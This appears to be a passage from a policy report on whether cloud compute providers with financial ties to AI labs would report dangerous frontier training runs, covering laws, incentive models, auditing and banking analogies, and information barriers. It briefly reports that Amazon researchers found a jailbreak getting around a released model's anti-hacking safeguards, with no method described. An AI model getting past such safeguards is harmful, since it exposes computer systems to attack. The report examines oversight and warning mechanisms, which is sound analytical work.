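The clause also had a gap that could exclude Tern's 50,000 chips. The California Senate Judiciary Committee quoted the bill's definition of a computing cluster, which required a theoretical capacity of at least $10^{20}$ operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s working with 16-bit numbers. Tern's chips would fall well short of that, even though they could pass $10^{26}$ operations in under two months. With 8-bit numbers, the same chips would be almost exactly at the threshold, and the definition did not specify which format to use.

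### State and European laws on frontier AI

A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill with no computing-cluster clause. It regulates frontier developers, meaning companies that train models using more than $10^{26}$ operations. They must report critical safety incidents to the state, and those with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish the framework they use to manage catastrophic risks. Google has these duties for Gemini, but SB 53 does not require it to report what Anthropic or SSI does on its chips.

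New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also regulates large frontier developers and does not require compute providers to report their customers. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and, according to Morrison Foerster's July 2026 alert *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. It too appears to leave reporting to the developers.

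SB 53 requires a lab to publish a safety framework only if its revenue exceeds $500 million, so SSI, which sells nothing, would be exempt however large a model it trained. If SSI used more than $10^{26}$ operations to train a model, it would still have to report critical safety incidents, but California would be relying on SSI to recognise and disclose them.

The European Union's AI Act imposes many duties on "providers", but it uses the word for a company that develops an AI model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A cloud company that only rents out the chips is not a provider in this sense. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training passes $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. Tern would have reached that point on day 6 of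 its run, but Northmoor would have had no duty under the Act to tell the Commission.

Providers have some reporting duties on other subjects. Heim and colleagues cite laws that require them to report child sexual abuse material, for example. Governments can also demand a provider's records through a warrant or similar order, as the FTC did with its study, but an official must first know that there is something to ask about.

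### Export controls on rented chips

The newest US rule on compute providers concerns foreign customers. In 2009 and 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took the position that renting out computing power was not an export. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that a Chinese company that needed a licence to buy certain chips could therefore rent them in a third country without one.

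On 19 November 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security introduced what is in effect a know-your-customer duty for part of the industry. Under its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a company needs a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre if it knows that the data centre will supply a significant amount of computing to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. The data centre needs its own licence if it takes on such customers later. Chip exporters such as Nvidia and data centre operators, including cloud companies, must investigate who owns or controls their customers.

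The threshold is low. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts it at 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 1,000 times 16, or 16,000, so the limit is around 750 H100s. At 40% utilisation, those chips would need more than ten years to perform $10^{26}$ operations. Data centres already serving such customers above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence.

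The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. The bill would let BIS regulate remote access directly (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026), whereas the November rule works through controls on the chips. The advocacy group FDD Action (2026) was still campaigning for the bill in late June.

Under the November rule, companies with headquarters in the US can receive advanced chips in Malaysia, Brazil and three other countries without the new licence, provided the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. Those reports cover where chips go and who gets them. Northmoor could rent 50,000 H100s in Texas to an American lab and see it pass $10^{26}$ operations without having to report anything under the rule, because the lab's headquarters are in the US and the chips never left the country.

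## Whether a provider would report a lucrative customer

Northmoor might choose to warn the government about Tern, and a future law might order it to. Either way, a government that counted on Northmoor for a warning would be assuming four things:

1. Northmoor notices that something is wrong.
2. It recognises the problem as dangerous.
3. It has a duty or a motive to report it.
4. No contrary interest outweighs that duty or motive.

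The government receives a warning only if all four conditions hold. If each had an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the government would learn of roughly 41% of the dangers.

The second premise often fails, because bills and power readings show the size of a training run but very little about what the model can do. Some people at a provider know more, though. Suppose a Northmoor engineer is helping Tern work out why its training run keeps crashing, and she sees test results suggesting that the half-trained model could help a novice make a biological weapon. She understands the results and tells her manager. Whether Northmoor reports them then depends on the last two premises.

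Northmoor has no legal duty to report, but it has reasons to. Its executives presumably don't want to help anyone make a weapon, they may worry about lawsuits, and they want to stay on good terms with a government that buys cloud services. A confidentiality agreement and a great deal of money weigh against reporting. The news also has to reach those executives, probably through an account manager whose bonus depends on how much Tern spends.

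### What a report would cost

Treat Northmoor, for the moment, as a company that cares only about money. Reporting pays when

$$qF + G > R + sL$$

Here $F$ is the penalty for staying silent and $q$ is the chance that Northmoor has to pay it. $G$ is the profit Northmoor's own models would gain from Tern's setback. $R$ is the chip-rental profit Northmoor would lose, $s$ is the share of Tern it owns, and $L$ is the fall in Tern's value that the report would cause. If a newspaper was going to publish the same facts a month later, $L$ is small, because Tern's value would have fallen anyway.

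Tern has grown since Northmoor first invested and is now worth $965 billion, the valuation *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) gives for Anthropic after a funding round that year. Northmoor owns 14% of Tern, close to Amazon's share of Anthropic. The remaining figures are invented. A report would cut Tern's value by a tenth, costing Northmoor about $13.5 billion on its shares. Tern would also take its work elsewhere, and Northmoor would lose $1.5 billion in profit before it found new customers for the chips. The fine for not reporting is $1 million, and the government always catches offenders.

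Northmoor would then give up $15 billion to avoid a $1 million fine. To change Northmoor's decision, the government would have to raise the fine to $15 billion. If the government caught only one silent provider in ten, the fine would have to be $150 billion, which is more than Northmoor's entire stake in Tern.

If the provider owned no shares in the lab, the cost of reporting would fall by 90% to $1.5 billion, which is still 1,500 times the fine. A rule against providers owning shares in labs would therefore remove most of the pressure not to report in this example, but it wouldn't make reporting worthwhile.

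The lost rent could be smaller than $1.5 billion, since a lab locked into minimum payments can't quickly punish its provider by leaving. During a shortage, the provider could also rent the same chips to someone else within days. A provider that owns no shares in the lab, has it locked into a contract and has other customers waiting might lose almost nothing directly by reporting it, though it would still have to reassure its other customers that it could keep their information confidential.

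Next, give Northmoor a model of its own, and suppose it would earn an extra $4 billion while Tern was in trouble:

| Northmoor's roles | Gain from reporting | Cost of reporting | More profitable choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | $0.001bn | $1.5bn | Silence |
| Supplier and investor | $0.001bn | $15bn | Silence |
| Supplier and rival | $4bn | $1.5bn | Report |
| Supplier, investor and rival | $4bn | $15bn | Silence |

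The incentives are worst when the customer is the provider's own AI division, as when Google trains Gemini on its own TPUs. The company then owns all of the lab, so $s$ is 1, and reporting it would not set back a competitor. Egan and Heim suggest that a reporting scheme might need to cover in-house computing too, by having large technology companies monitor and record their own use. This would at least document the use, but the company would still decide whether to report itself.

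A provider might also help a customer mislead regulators, which may be worse than staying silent. Heim and colleagues warn that labs and providers with close financial ties have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting", since both profit from rapid progress. If Tern falsely told a regulator that it had used $9 \times 10^{25}$ operations, and the regulator asked Northmoor to confirm the figure, Northmoor would share Tern's incentive to lie.

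### Reports from a rival

In the third row of the table, Northmoor reports Tern and comes out $2.5 billion ahead. This doesn't solve the problem, because no term in the inequality depends on whether Tern's training run is dangerous. Northmoor would make the same $2.5 billion from a false alarm, provided the government believed it.

Too many false reports would make the true ones hard to pick out. Suppose two of 100 large training runs are dangerous, and providers with no models of their own report 80% of the dangerous runs and, by honest mistake, 2% of the harmless ones. An agency would receive between three and four reports, and nearly half would be right. If rivalry led the providers to report 20% of the harmless runs instead, the agency would receive about 21 reports, and only one in 13 would be right. It would have to investigate about a fifth of the runs and might still miss a dangerous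 one.

A penalty for false reports would discourage the crudest ones, but a self-serving report need not contain a lie. Northmoor could report a real but ambiguous test result from Tern while ignoring the same result in its own laboratory, and claim that it was being careful. It could also time the report to its advantage, for example by sending it the week before Tern released a new product.

The power to report is useful even to a provider that never uses it. If Northmoor's negotiator mentions during Tern's contract renewal that her engineers have concerns about the latest run, Tern might well agree to a higher price.

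An agency should give more weight to a report from a provider that owns shares in the lab than to one from a rival with no shares. The rival may just want the business, whereas the investor is acting against its own financial interest and so probably believes what it is saying. That financial interest also gives the investor the strongest reason not to report the lab.

### When the customer pays the watcher

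Other industries already rely on companies to report on the people who pay them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that could pollute heavily have to hire a private auditor, who measures their emissions three times a year and reports to the state's pollution regulator. Yet a factory could buy a report for $200 to $300, less than it cost to take the measurements, even though the regulator had to recertify each audit team every two years and could strike off an auditor who filed false reports.

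Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement over two years. Their sample was 473 factories, and they put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, so the factory could not shop around.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees. Factories under the old rules reported paying about 24,000.
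- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned more.

Engineers also took readings at some of the factories under the old rules, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with the actual pollution. For airborne particles, the auditors reported 7% of readings above the legal limit, but the engineers found 59% above it. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a factory was within the limit.

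Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely. Factories responded by cutting emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest sites. Auditing firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported higher pollution at factories where the new rules applied, so the difference cannot be explained by honest firms joining the new scheme and dishonest ones staying out.

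This is strong evidence that who pays a watcher, and whether anyone checks its work, can change what it reports. The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. For example, an auditor with a guaranteed fee could still take a bribe if nobody repeated the readings. So the experiment doesn't show that selling their shares in labs would be enough to make providers reliable.

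A compute provider is probably less reliable than these auditors in two respects. An auditor has to file a report on every factory, whereas a provider that says nothing attracts no attention. Pollution also has a legal limit and a standard way of measuring it, so a second engineer can catch a lie, but two honest experts could disagree about whether a half-trained model is dangerous. On the other hand, Gujarat's auditors were small firms competing for cheap work, with little to lose, while Amazon and Google can survive the loss of any one customer. Changing cloud companies is also much harder than changing auditors.

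A company may be more biased toward customers who bring it more business. Credit-rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, and they earn most of their fees from those borrowers. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by borrowers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by borrowers plausibly had more business at stake.

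### When the watcher's owners hold shares in the customer

Credit ratings also provide a rare test of whether shareholdings can affect a judgement. Moody's, one of the two largest rating agencies, went public in 2000. Its two biggest long-term shareholders, Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway and the fund manager Davis Selected Advisors, also owned large stakes in companies whose bonds Moody's rated. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015) asked in *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* whether those companies got better ratings.

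They compared the ratings that Moody's and its main competitor, S&P, gave to 9,550 bonds issued between 2001 and 2010. Both agencies rated the same bonds, so anything that made a borrower safer should have raised both ratings. Relative to S&P, Moody's rated bonds 0.467 notches higher when they came from companies in which its shareholders had major holdings. A notch is one step on the rating scale. The difference was greater when the holding was larger and when the shareholder had owned it for longer.

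Kedia and colleagues found no sign that the favoured borrowers were less likely to default than S&P's ratings implied, which suggests that Moody's didn't simply know more about these companies. Moody's also hadn't favoured the same companies before its own shares were listed. The Financial Times quoted a Moody's statement that any such overlap in ownership had "absolutely no bearing on our ratings actions". The study is a working paper based on statistical comparisons, and it contains no record of a shareholder asking for a favour. Still, the pattern fits bias better than the alternatives the researchers tested.

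Half a notch is a small bias, and Moody's did not rate failing companies as safe. A provider with shares in a lab might likewise report an obvious catastrophe but keep quiet about ambiguous evidence, and most early evidence of danger in a training run would be ambiguous.

The more worrying result for AI is that Moody's was slower than S&P to downgrade companies in which its big shareholders owned large stakes. It took 71 days longer to make the same downgrade, but was no slower with upgrades. Tern's run in the earlier example lasted 100 days. A provider that took an extra 71 days to decide that the evidence was serious could easily report it only after the run had ended, without ever having decided to hide it.

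Amazon and Google have a more direct interest in Anthropic than Moody's had in these borrowers, because Moody's shareholders, not Moody's itself, owned stakes in them. Kedia and colleagues could detect the bias only because S&P had rated the same bonds. A lab's training run usually has one host, so researchers would have no second assessment to compare with the first.

### When the law requires reports

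A duty to report suspicious customers can fail badly. TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the US, pleaded guilty in October 2024 to conspiring to launder money and to breaking the Bank Secrecy Act, which contains the reporting rules.

According to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024), the bank chose not to monitor most kinds of transaction automatically, which left 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, unmonitored from January 2018 to April 2024. Senior executives had imposed what they called a "flat cost paradigm", under which budgets could not grow from year to year even as profits and risks increased. Regulators and the bank's own auditors complained repeatedly. Three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank's accounts between 2019 and 2023.

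TD Bank failed mostly by not monitoring its customers. Monitoring costs money, earns none and occasionally loses a customer, so a bank has reason to do as little as the law allows. A compute provider has the same incentive, so the four premises are not independent. A provider with a strong interest in staying silent doesn't have to suppress bad news if it never hires anyone who could recognise it. Northmoor could tell its engineers to fix Tern's crashes and ignore the test results, and then no one would have to decide whether to report Tern.

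In some cases the bank did know. It told branches to stop filing internal reports on certain suspicious customers. It also let more than $5 billion move through accounts it had already decided to close. One network gave employees gift cards worth more than $57,000 so that they would keep processing its cash deposits.

One bank's guilty plea cannot show how often banks fail to report, and prosecutors describe the worst cases. Banks also have millions of customers, few of whom matter much to profits, and they don't usually own shares in the customers they might report. These differences suggest that a bank should find it easier to report a customer than a compute provider would. The law also forbids banks to tell customers they have been reported, but Tern could easily guess who had reported it because only a few companies could have seen the evidence.

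Monitoring customers is easier for a compute provider than for a bank in one respect. A bank looks for suspicious patterns among billions of transactions, whereas a provider has perhaps a dozen customers capable of a frontier training run. It could watch all of them closely for very little money, so the volume of work would hardly excuse not doing so.

### Why a provider might report anyway

Companies with a conflict of interest often say that their reputation keeps them honest. Rating agencies, for example, argue that nobody would pay for ratings that investors didn't trust. Kedia and colleagues review several studies that question this. In one, Becker and Milbourn found that ratings from Moody's and S&P got worse as a third agency took more business. In another, Partnoy argues that the big agencies prospered partly because regulations required their ratings, whether or not they were accurate.

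The argument is weaker still for compute providers, whose customers don't pay them for warnings. A cloud company's reputation among labs depends on reliable machines and discretion. It also has a reputation to protect with governments and the public, and it might never recover if people blamed it for hiding a catastrophe. But it would suffer that damage only if the catastrophe happened and investigators found out what it had known.

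Legal liability could do more. TD Bank agreed to pay the Justice Department over $1.8 billion, and White & Case's *Lessons Learned from DOJ’s First Money Laundering Plea* puts its total fines at $3 billion, which is less than a quarter of what Northmoor would lose on its shares by reporting Tern. The settlement also capped the bank's assets and limited its expansion, and such penalties can hurt a large company far more than a fine. A cloud company that could not open new data centres for two years would lose more than any lab was worth to it as a customer. But the deterrent can be slow to take effect. TD Bank's failures lasted from 2014 to 2023, and it was not punished until 2024.

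The inequality so far leaves out what an investor could lose in a disaster. If a catastrophe at Tern wiped out the company, Northmoor would lose its whole $135 billion stake, while reporting would cost it $15 billion. So even if it faced no fine and had no moral concerns, Northmoor should report if it thinks doing so would cut the chance of such a disaster by more than about 11 percentage points.

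The public would want a warning at a much lower probability of disaster. A 1% chance of a catastrophe that killed thousands of people would justify one, but Northmoor would expect to save only $1.35 billion by giving it. A smaller stake would not help much, because it reduces Northmoor's losses from a report and from a disaster in the same proportion. Ignoring rent, the threshold for reporting equals the fraction of Tern's value that a report would destroy, which is 10% here, whether Northmoor owns 14% of the company or 1%.

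An investor who fears a disaster can also speak to the lab in private instead of reporting it. If Tern has made an honest mistake, a call from Northmoor may get it fixed faster than a regulator could, and the shares keep their value. This is a safety benefit of close ties, though outsiders would never hear about it. A private warning fails when Tern already knows about the danger and has decided to carry on.

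Employees may speak out when their company will not. An engineer who has seen alarming test results doesn't share Northmoor's 14% stake in Tern, and she may care more about her conscience than the company's profits. But she could lose her job and face a lawsuit, and the finance industry's record is discouraging. TD Bank's staff wrote to one another that the bank was an "easy target" for criminals, and it remained one for years. Kedia and colleagues describe former Moody's employees telling investigators how the company's culture had changed after 2000, but those employees were speaking after the financial crisis, too late to prevent the damage caused by the ratings. A company can also select for staff who won't object. A manager at Moody's reportedly replaced nearly all the analysts in one group with people willing to use a new and possibly laxer method.

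Cloud companies have sometimes acted against customers. Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler in January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after The Guardian reported that the Israeli military was using Microsoft's cloud to store intercepted Palestinian phone calls. These cases show that a provider may give up some revenue under pressure, even when the customer is part of an influential government. In both cases, however, the public already knew about the problem. Microsoft said it had relied on its own business records and had not looked at the customer's content, so it needed journalists to tell it where to look. Neither customer was a large part of the provider's business, and the provider did not own shares in either.

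### Amazon's warning about Anthropic

No compute provider is publicly known to have reported a frontier training run to a government on safety grounds. This is only weak evidence that providers are unwilling to report, because they have had no duty to do so, they may have seen nothing alarming, and any reports may have been confidential.

The closest known case concerns a finished model. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with safeguards meant to stop people using it for hacking. Amazon researchers soon found a way around the safeguards, known as a jailbreak, and Amazon told Anthropic. Two days after the release, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials on a call about something else. Nolan reports, citing two sources familiar with Amazon, that the officials encouraged Jassy to tell the treasury secretary,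 Scott Bessent, and that he did so the same day.

On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In response, Anthropic switched off both models worldwide. The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026), a Reuters report citing one source, describes Jassy as "among tech leaders" who had raised concerns, so the government may not have acted on his word alone. Fortune (2026) reports that at the end of the month the government relaxed the controls and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5.

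Amazon was Anthropic's supplier, one of its largest shareholders and a competitor, and the model above predicts that a company in that position would keep quiet. One explanation for why Jassy spoke up anyway is that he did not expect to cost Anthropic anything. Fable was already on sale, so any customer might have found the same jailbreak, and Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about other labs' models too. Amazon also had interests to protect, since it runs computer systems that hackers would like to break into. Neither explanation would apply to a secret training run whose main potential victims were members of the public.

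Rivalry is another possible explanation, because Amazon sells its own Nova models. No public evidence shows that this influenced Jassy, and Amazon had far more money in Anthropic than it could plausibly have made from a few weeks of extra Nova sales. But suspicion arose immediately, and Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026) called the episode an investor conflict of interest with no established precedent. The White House adviser David Sacks instead saw Amazon's partnership with Anthropic as a reason to believe the warning, if Amazon was the unnamed source he described as "a highly credible trusted partner of both Anthropic and the US government".

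Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak by testing a product, as an outside security company might have. The reports give no sign that they used anything Amazon had learned from hosting Anthropic's training runs. The case is therefore good evidence that a provider with a large stake in a lab will sometimes pass on bad news about it, but very weak evidence that the provider would do so about a model that only it and the lab knew existed.

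Other executives will have noticed that a remark on a call about another subject helped take a partner's best model off the market within about a day. Someone in Jassy's position might now say nothing, or call only the lab. Yet speaking up may not have hurt Amazon much, since the controls lasted less than three weeks.

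## How information barriers work and where they fail

When Amazon's researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, they appear to have used only what any customer could see. A lab wants the same limit to apply to everyone at its provider who builds competing models. The usual safeguard is an information barrier, or firewall. FTC staff did not examine these barriers in their study of the AI partnerships, so the best evidence on how well barriers work comes from other industries.

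### The layers of a barrier

A barrier usually starts with a contract that defines which information is confidential, what the provider may use it for and who may see it. The contract can't stop anyone from forwarding an email, but the lab can sue for damages if it finds out. Honest employees also learn the rules from the contract, which probably prevents more leaks than the threat of a lawsuit does.

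The provider then puts the people who need the information into their own team, with their own offices and managers. Ideally their pay depends on how well they serve customers, not on the success of the company's own models, although technology companies often pay staff partly in shares of the whole company. The team will sometimes need help from people outside it, such as the designer of a chip that keeps overheating. A good barrier allows these conversations but requires a lawyer or compliance officer to approve and record them.

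Technical controls make some leaks difficult, not just against the rules. A lab can keep the encryption keys to its stored files on its own equipment, so an employee of the provider who opened those files would see only scrambled data. Access logs record who opened which file. Isolated hardware keeps other customers' programs off the lab's machines, and confidential computing can protect data while a chip is processing it.

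### Following a chip order through the provider

Suppose Tern, which already rents 50,000 chips from Northmoor, asks for 40,000 more by March. Northmoor's model developers would want to know about the request because it suggests that Tern has found something worth scaling up.

Tern makes its request to its account manager at Northmoor. The barrier works so far, because the contract allows her to use the request only to supply Tern, and she works in the cloud division, which has no models of its own to promote.

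She passes the request to the planners who find space and electricity. They need the number of chips, the date and the site, but not the customer's name, so Northmoor gives Tern a code name. The planners may still guess who the customer is, because very few customers order 40,000 chips at once.

Then Northmoor discovers that only 60,000 chips will arrive by March, and its own model division has already asked for 30,000. If the head of the model division attends the meeting where the chips are divided, she learns about Tern's order without anyone breaking a rule. If Northmoor keeps her out, she still learns afterwards that her division will get 20,000 chips instead of 30,000. She can guess that a large customer has placed an unexpected order, and only a few labs could have done so.

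Technical controls barely help here. Tern can encrypt its own files, but the order is part of Northmoor's business records. A log may record who opened the order, but not who mentioned it in conversation.

Tern's training code is much easier to protect. The account manager never needs it, encryption can keep it from the planners, and the division of chips between customers does not depend on it. A barrier therefore works best for the contents of a lab's files and worst for facts the provider must act on. Northmoor could partly reduce this weakness by setting its model division's share of every delivery a year ahead, so that unexpected news from Tern would not change it. But it would then sometimes have to leave chips with a division that no longer needed them.

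### What the providers promise

The big cloud companies make fairly strong public promises about customers' content. Google's standard cloud terms let it process customer data only on the customer's instructions and forbid it to train AI models on that data without permission. Amazon's customer agreement bars it from looking at or using customers' content except to run the service or comply with the law. Microsoft's data protection terms bar it from mining customer data for advertising, or for market research aimed at new products, unless the customer instructs it to.

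These promises cover much less of what a provider records while serving the customer. Amazon's definition of content leaves out account information. Google separates the personal information it collects while running an account from the data customers store, and allows itself more uses of the account information, including improving its services. Microsoft's terms permit some processing for its own business operations, a category that has included capacity planning and product strategy. This is harmless for most customers, but when the customer is a lab, the 40,000 chips would appear in capacity planning.

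Cloud terms also don't cover what a company learns as a shareholder. An investor's confidentiality duties normally come from the investment agreement or from a separate agreement signed before due diligence. Large labs can also negotiate stricter cloud terms, so their private contracts may close gaps that the standard ones leave open.

Nvidia holds little of its customers' content. It learns about them through orders, technical support and investments, but its promises about that information are mostly in private agreements. No published Nvidia policy appears to restrict who at the company may use what it learned from its access to SSI's research.

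Google does not appear to have published any description of a barrier between Google Cloud and Google DeepMind. Its general promise about customer data presumably binds both, so DeepMind would not be allowed to train Gemini on files that Anthropic keeps in Google's cloud. But the public terms don't cover whether a DeepMind manager may find out how many TPUs Anthropic wants next spring. Google may well have strict internal rules, but a lab cannot judge them from outside.

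### The Broadcom and Northrop firewalls

US regulators have twice in the past decade ordered a detailed firewall for a company that was about to compete with its own customer.

Broadcom designed custom chips for Cisco's fibre channel switches, which connect servers to storage in data centres, and needed confidential details of Cisco's products to do so. In 2016 Broadcom agreed to buy Brocade, the only other maker of such switches, for $5.9 billion. According to the FTC's *Broadcom Limited and Brocade Communications Systems, Inc.; Analysis To Aid Public Comment* (2017), Broadcom could have used those details to weaken Cisco, or the two companies could have found it easier to keep prices high together.

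The FTC allowed the purchase on conditions that correspond closely to the layers above:

- Only authorised staff in the group that made Cisco's chips could see Cisco's information, and they could use it only for that work.
- The group had separate facilities and its own computer system.
- Each authorised person signed a non-disclosure agreement.
- Anyone who left the group had to wait 12 months before working on competing switches or on the chips for them.
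- An independent monitor checked compliance for five years, which the FTC could extend to ten.

Broadcom or its predecessor had already signed four confidentiality agreements with Cisco. The FTC evidently thought these insufficient on their own and wrote their non-disclosure terms into the order, so that Cisco would no longer have to enforce them alone.

No breach of the Broadcom order is publicly known, which is mildly encouraging. But Broadcom was an easy case because it had to protect only one customer's information about one kind of product, in a market that was flat or shrinking. A frontier lab deals with its provider's chip designers, network engineers, salespeople and finance staff, and often also sells its models through the provider.

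In 2018 Northrop Grumman, which builds missile systems, bought Orbital ATK for $7.8 billion. Orbital was one of only two big American makers of the solid rocket motors that propel missiles, so Northrop's competitors would have to buy motors from Northrop. The FTC (2018) required Northrop to supply them on fair terms and to put a firewall between the motor business and the rest of the company. The Department of Defense appointed a compliance officer to oversee this. The department's *Notice to Publicize Consent Order* (2024) explains that the firewall protects information belonging to competing motor makers as well as competing missile builders, because a missile company that uses another supplier's motors may know a lot about that supplier's designs.

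Within 18 months, Boeing dropped out of a competition with Northrop to build a new nuclear missile, arguing that owning the motor maker gave Northrop an unfair advantage. Northrop won as the only bidder. In October 2019 the FTC started investigating whether Northrop had complied with the order in a missile competition, probably this one, and the investigation was still open almost three years later, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Northrop CEO says company complying with FTC order* (2022). Politico reported that the agency was considering legal action. Northrop denied any breach, and no public finding against it seems to have followed.

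The dispute may have concerned prices and terms more than leaked secrets, so it doesn't prove that the firewall failed. But it does suggest that an order can do little to help a competitor in time. If the FTC had found a breach in 2022, it would have been too late for the competitor to win the contract.

Northrop Grumman (2026) petitioned in March to end the order 12 years early. It argued that compliance took its staff a great many hours (the number is redacted) and that without the order it could speed up missile programmes by several months. It also pointed to eight new companies making rocket motors. Lockheed Martin, which buys Northrop's motors and competes with it, objected that none of the newcomers had reached full production. Lockheed's examples of weapons for which Northrop is still the only source include the Trident D5 nuclear missile (Breaking Defense, *Lockheed opposes Northrop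 bid to remove firewall on solid rocket motor business*, 2026).

Newsroom America's *FTC Narrows 2018 Northrop Grumman Order to Large Solid Rocket Motors* (2026) reported that on 25 November 2026 the FTC limited the order to missile competitions involving large solid rocket motors. This looks like a sensible compromise, since a customer with other suppliers can punish a leak by leaving. AI labs also have more than one supplier, but many of Anthropic's payments are due even if it leaves.

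### Nvidia's attempt to buy Arm

Arm designs processors and licenses the designs to hundreds of companies, including Apple and Amazon. It did not sell competing chips, so they could safely tell it their plans. In 2020 Nvidia agreed to buy Arm for $40 billion. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promised not to meddle with Arm's business model, according to Michigan Public (2021). Alphabet and Microsoft were among the companies that complained the merger would give Nvidia too much power over Arm.

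The FTC sued to block Nvidia's $40 billion acquisition of Arm in December 2021, partly because Nvidia would gain access to its competitors' sensitive information. The agency argued that licensees shared this information with Arm because Arm was "a neutral partner, not a rival chipmaker". According to Skadden's *FTC Sues to Block $40 Billion Nvidia Acquisition of Arm* (2021), the FTC also alleged that Nvidia would probably earn more from extra sales of its own products than from continuing to license Arm's designs neutrally. If so, even owning all of Arm would not have given Nvidia enough reason to keep Arm's licensing fair.

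Nvidia abandoned the purchase in February 2022, so nobody ever tested its promises or the FTC's predictions. But one harm the FTC described in its complaint requires no misconduct. It feared a "critical loss of trust" in Arm, with licensees sharing less because they no longer felt safe. A lab that distrusts its compute provider might similarly withhold details of a crash and wait longer for a fix. This would happen even if the provider's barrier were perfect, because the lab couldn't know that it was.

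### Amazon and its sellers

Amazon runs a marketplace for independent sellers and also sells its own goods there, much as a cloud company hosts other developers' models alongside its own. For years Amazon had an internal policy against using data on individual sellers to help its own sales. When members of Congress asked about the policy in 2020, Jeff Bezos, then its chief executive, said, "I can't guarantee you that that policy has never been violated."

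Amazon's own auditors warned senior managers in 2015 that 4,700 employees working on the company's own sales had unauthorised access to sellers' data, and that one had used it to improve sales, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Knew Seller Data Was Used To Boost Company Sales*, which summarises a Politico report. Amazon had a rule against this but had not built the technical controls to enforce it. The access came from a tool that let staff view and edit accounts as if they were the sellers. Employees around the world could use the tool until at least 2018, according to HITB's *4,700 Amazon employees had unauthorized access to private seller data*.

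The public learned of the audit six years later, and only because someone showed it to a journalist. The House Judiciary Committee later asked for the records behind Amazon's claim that its investigations had found no evidence of regular, intentional misuse, but Amazon refused to provide them. A seller whose best product suddenly faced an Amazon-branded competitor had no way to establish whether the data had played a role.

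Amazon defended a former employee who had looked up sales of two products by saying he had used "only aggregate data", a phrase quoted by House Judiciary Committee Democrats. Aggregation is a good safeguard when it combines data from thousands of sellers, but if one seller accounts for nearly all the sales of a product, the total is close to that seller's private figure. The same problem would be severe for compute providers, because "total demand from large AI customers" might cover only two labs.

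The European Commission opened a formal investigation of Amazon in 2019, concerned that the company could take fewer risks than other retailers because it drew on sensitive data from 800,000 active sellers in the EU. In December 2022 the Commission accepted commitments from Amazon without deciding whether it had broken the law. IEU Monitoring's *EU Commission accepts commitments by Amazon* (2022) reprints the terms. For five years, Amazon may not use sellers' non-public data, individual or aggregate, for its own retail business, whether people or algorithms make the decisions. An independent trustee monitors compliance, and sellers can complain through a central channel. If Amazon breaches the commitments, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its annual turnover without first proving an antitrust violation.

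This is a better model for AI than the standard cloud terms. It covers the records a platform creates about its users, which the cloud companies' promises about content largely leave out, and it bans Amazon from using the data even when an employee has permission to see it. There is little evidence of how well it has worked. No fine for a breach appears to be public, which could mean that Amazon has complied or that the trustee has missed a breach.

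### Research at investment banks

Investment banks had barriers between departments long before cloud companies existed, and in the 1990s some of them failed badly. Banks earned large fees for helping companies sell shares, and they also employed analysts who told the public which shares to buy. Some analysts publicly praised companies that they disparaged in private emails, because a bad rating could lose the bank a client.

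In 2003 ten large firms agreed to pay about $1.4 billion to settle charges by US regulators. They had to give research and banking separate physical spaces and separate reporting lines. Bankers could no longer influence analysts' pay, and a lawyer or compliance officer had to attend most conversations between the two groups. The firms also paid for independent research for their customers.

Analysts' ratings are public, so Ohad Kadan and three other finance researchers could compare recommendations from before and after the settlement and the related rules. Afterward, analysts whose bank did business with a company were no longer more likely than other analysts to rate it highly, but they were still more reluctant to rate it poorly.

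The settlement was aimed at bias more than leaks, but it is the best of these cases for judging whether rules on pay and reporting lines can change behaviour, and they evidently can. Analysts were still reluctant to give bad news about clients, however, which suggests that even a well-separated cloud division might not volunteer a warning about a lab. The rules also didn't prevent every lapse. In 2014 a US regulator fined ten firms, several of them parties to the original settlement, a total of $43.5 million for letting analysts help them compete for work on the planned Toys "R" Us share offering.

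### Executives, transfers and memory

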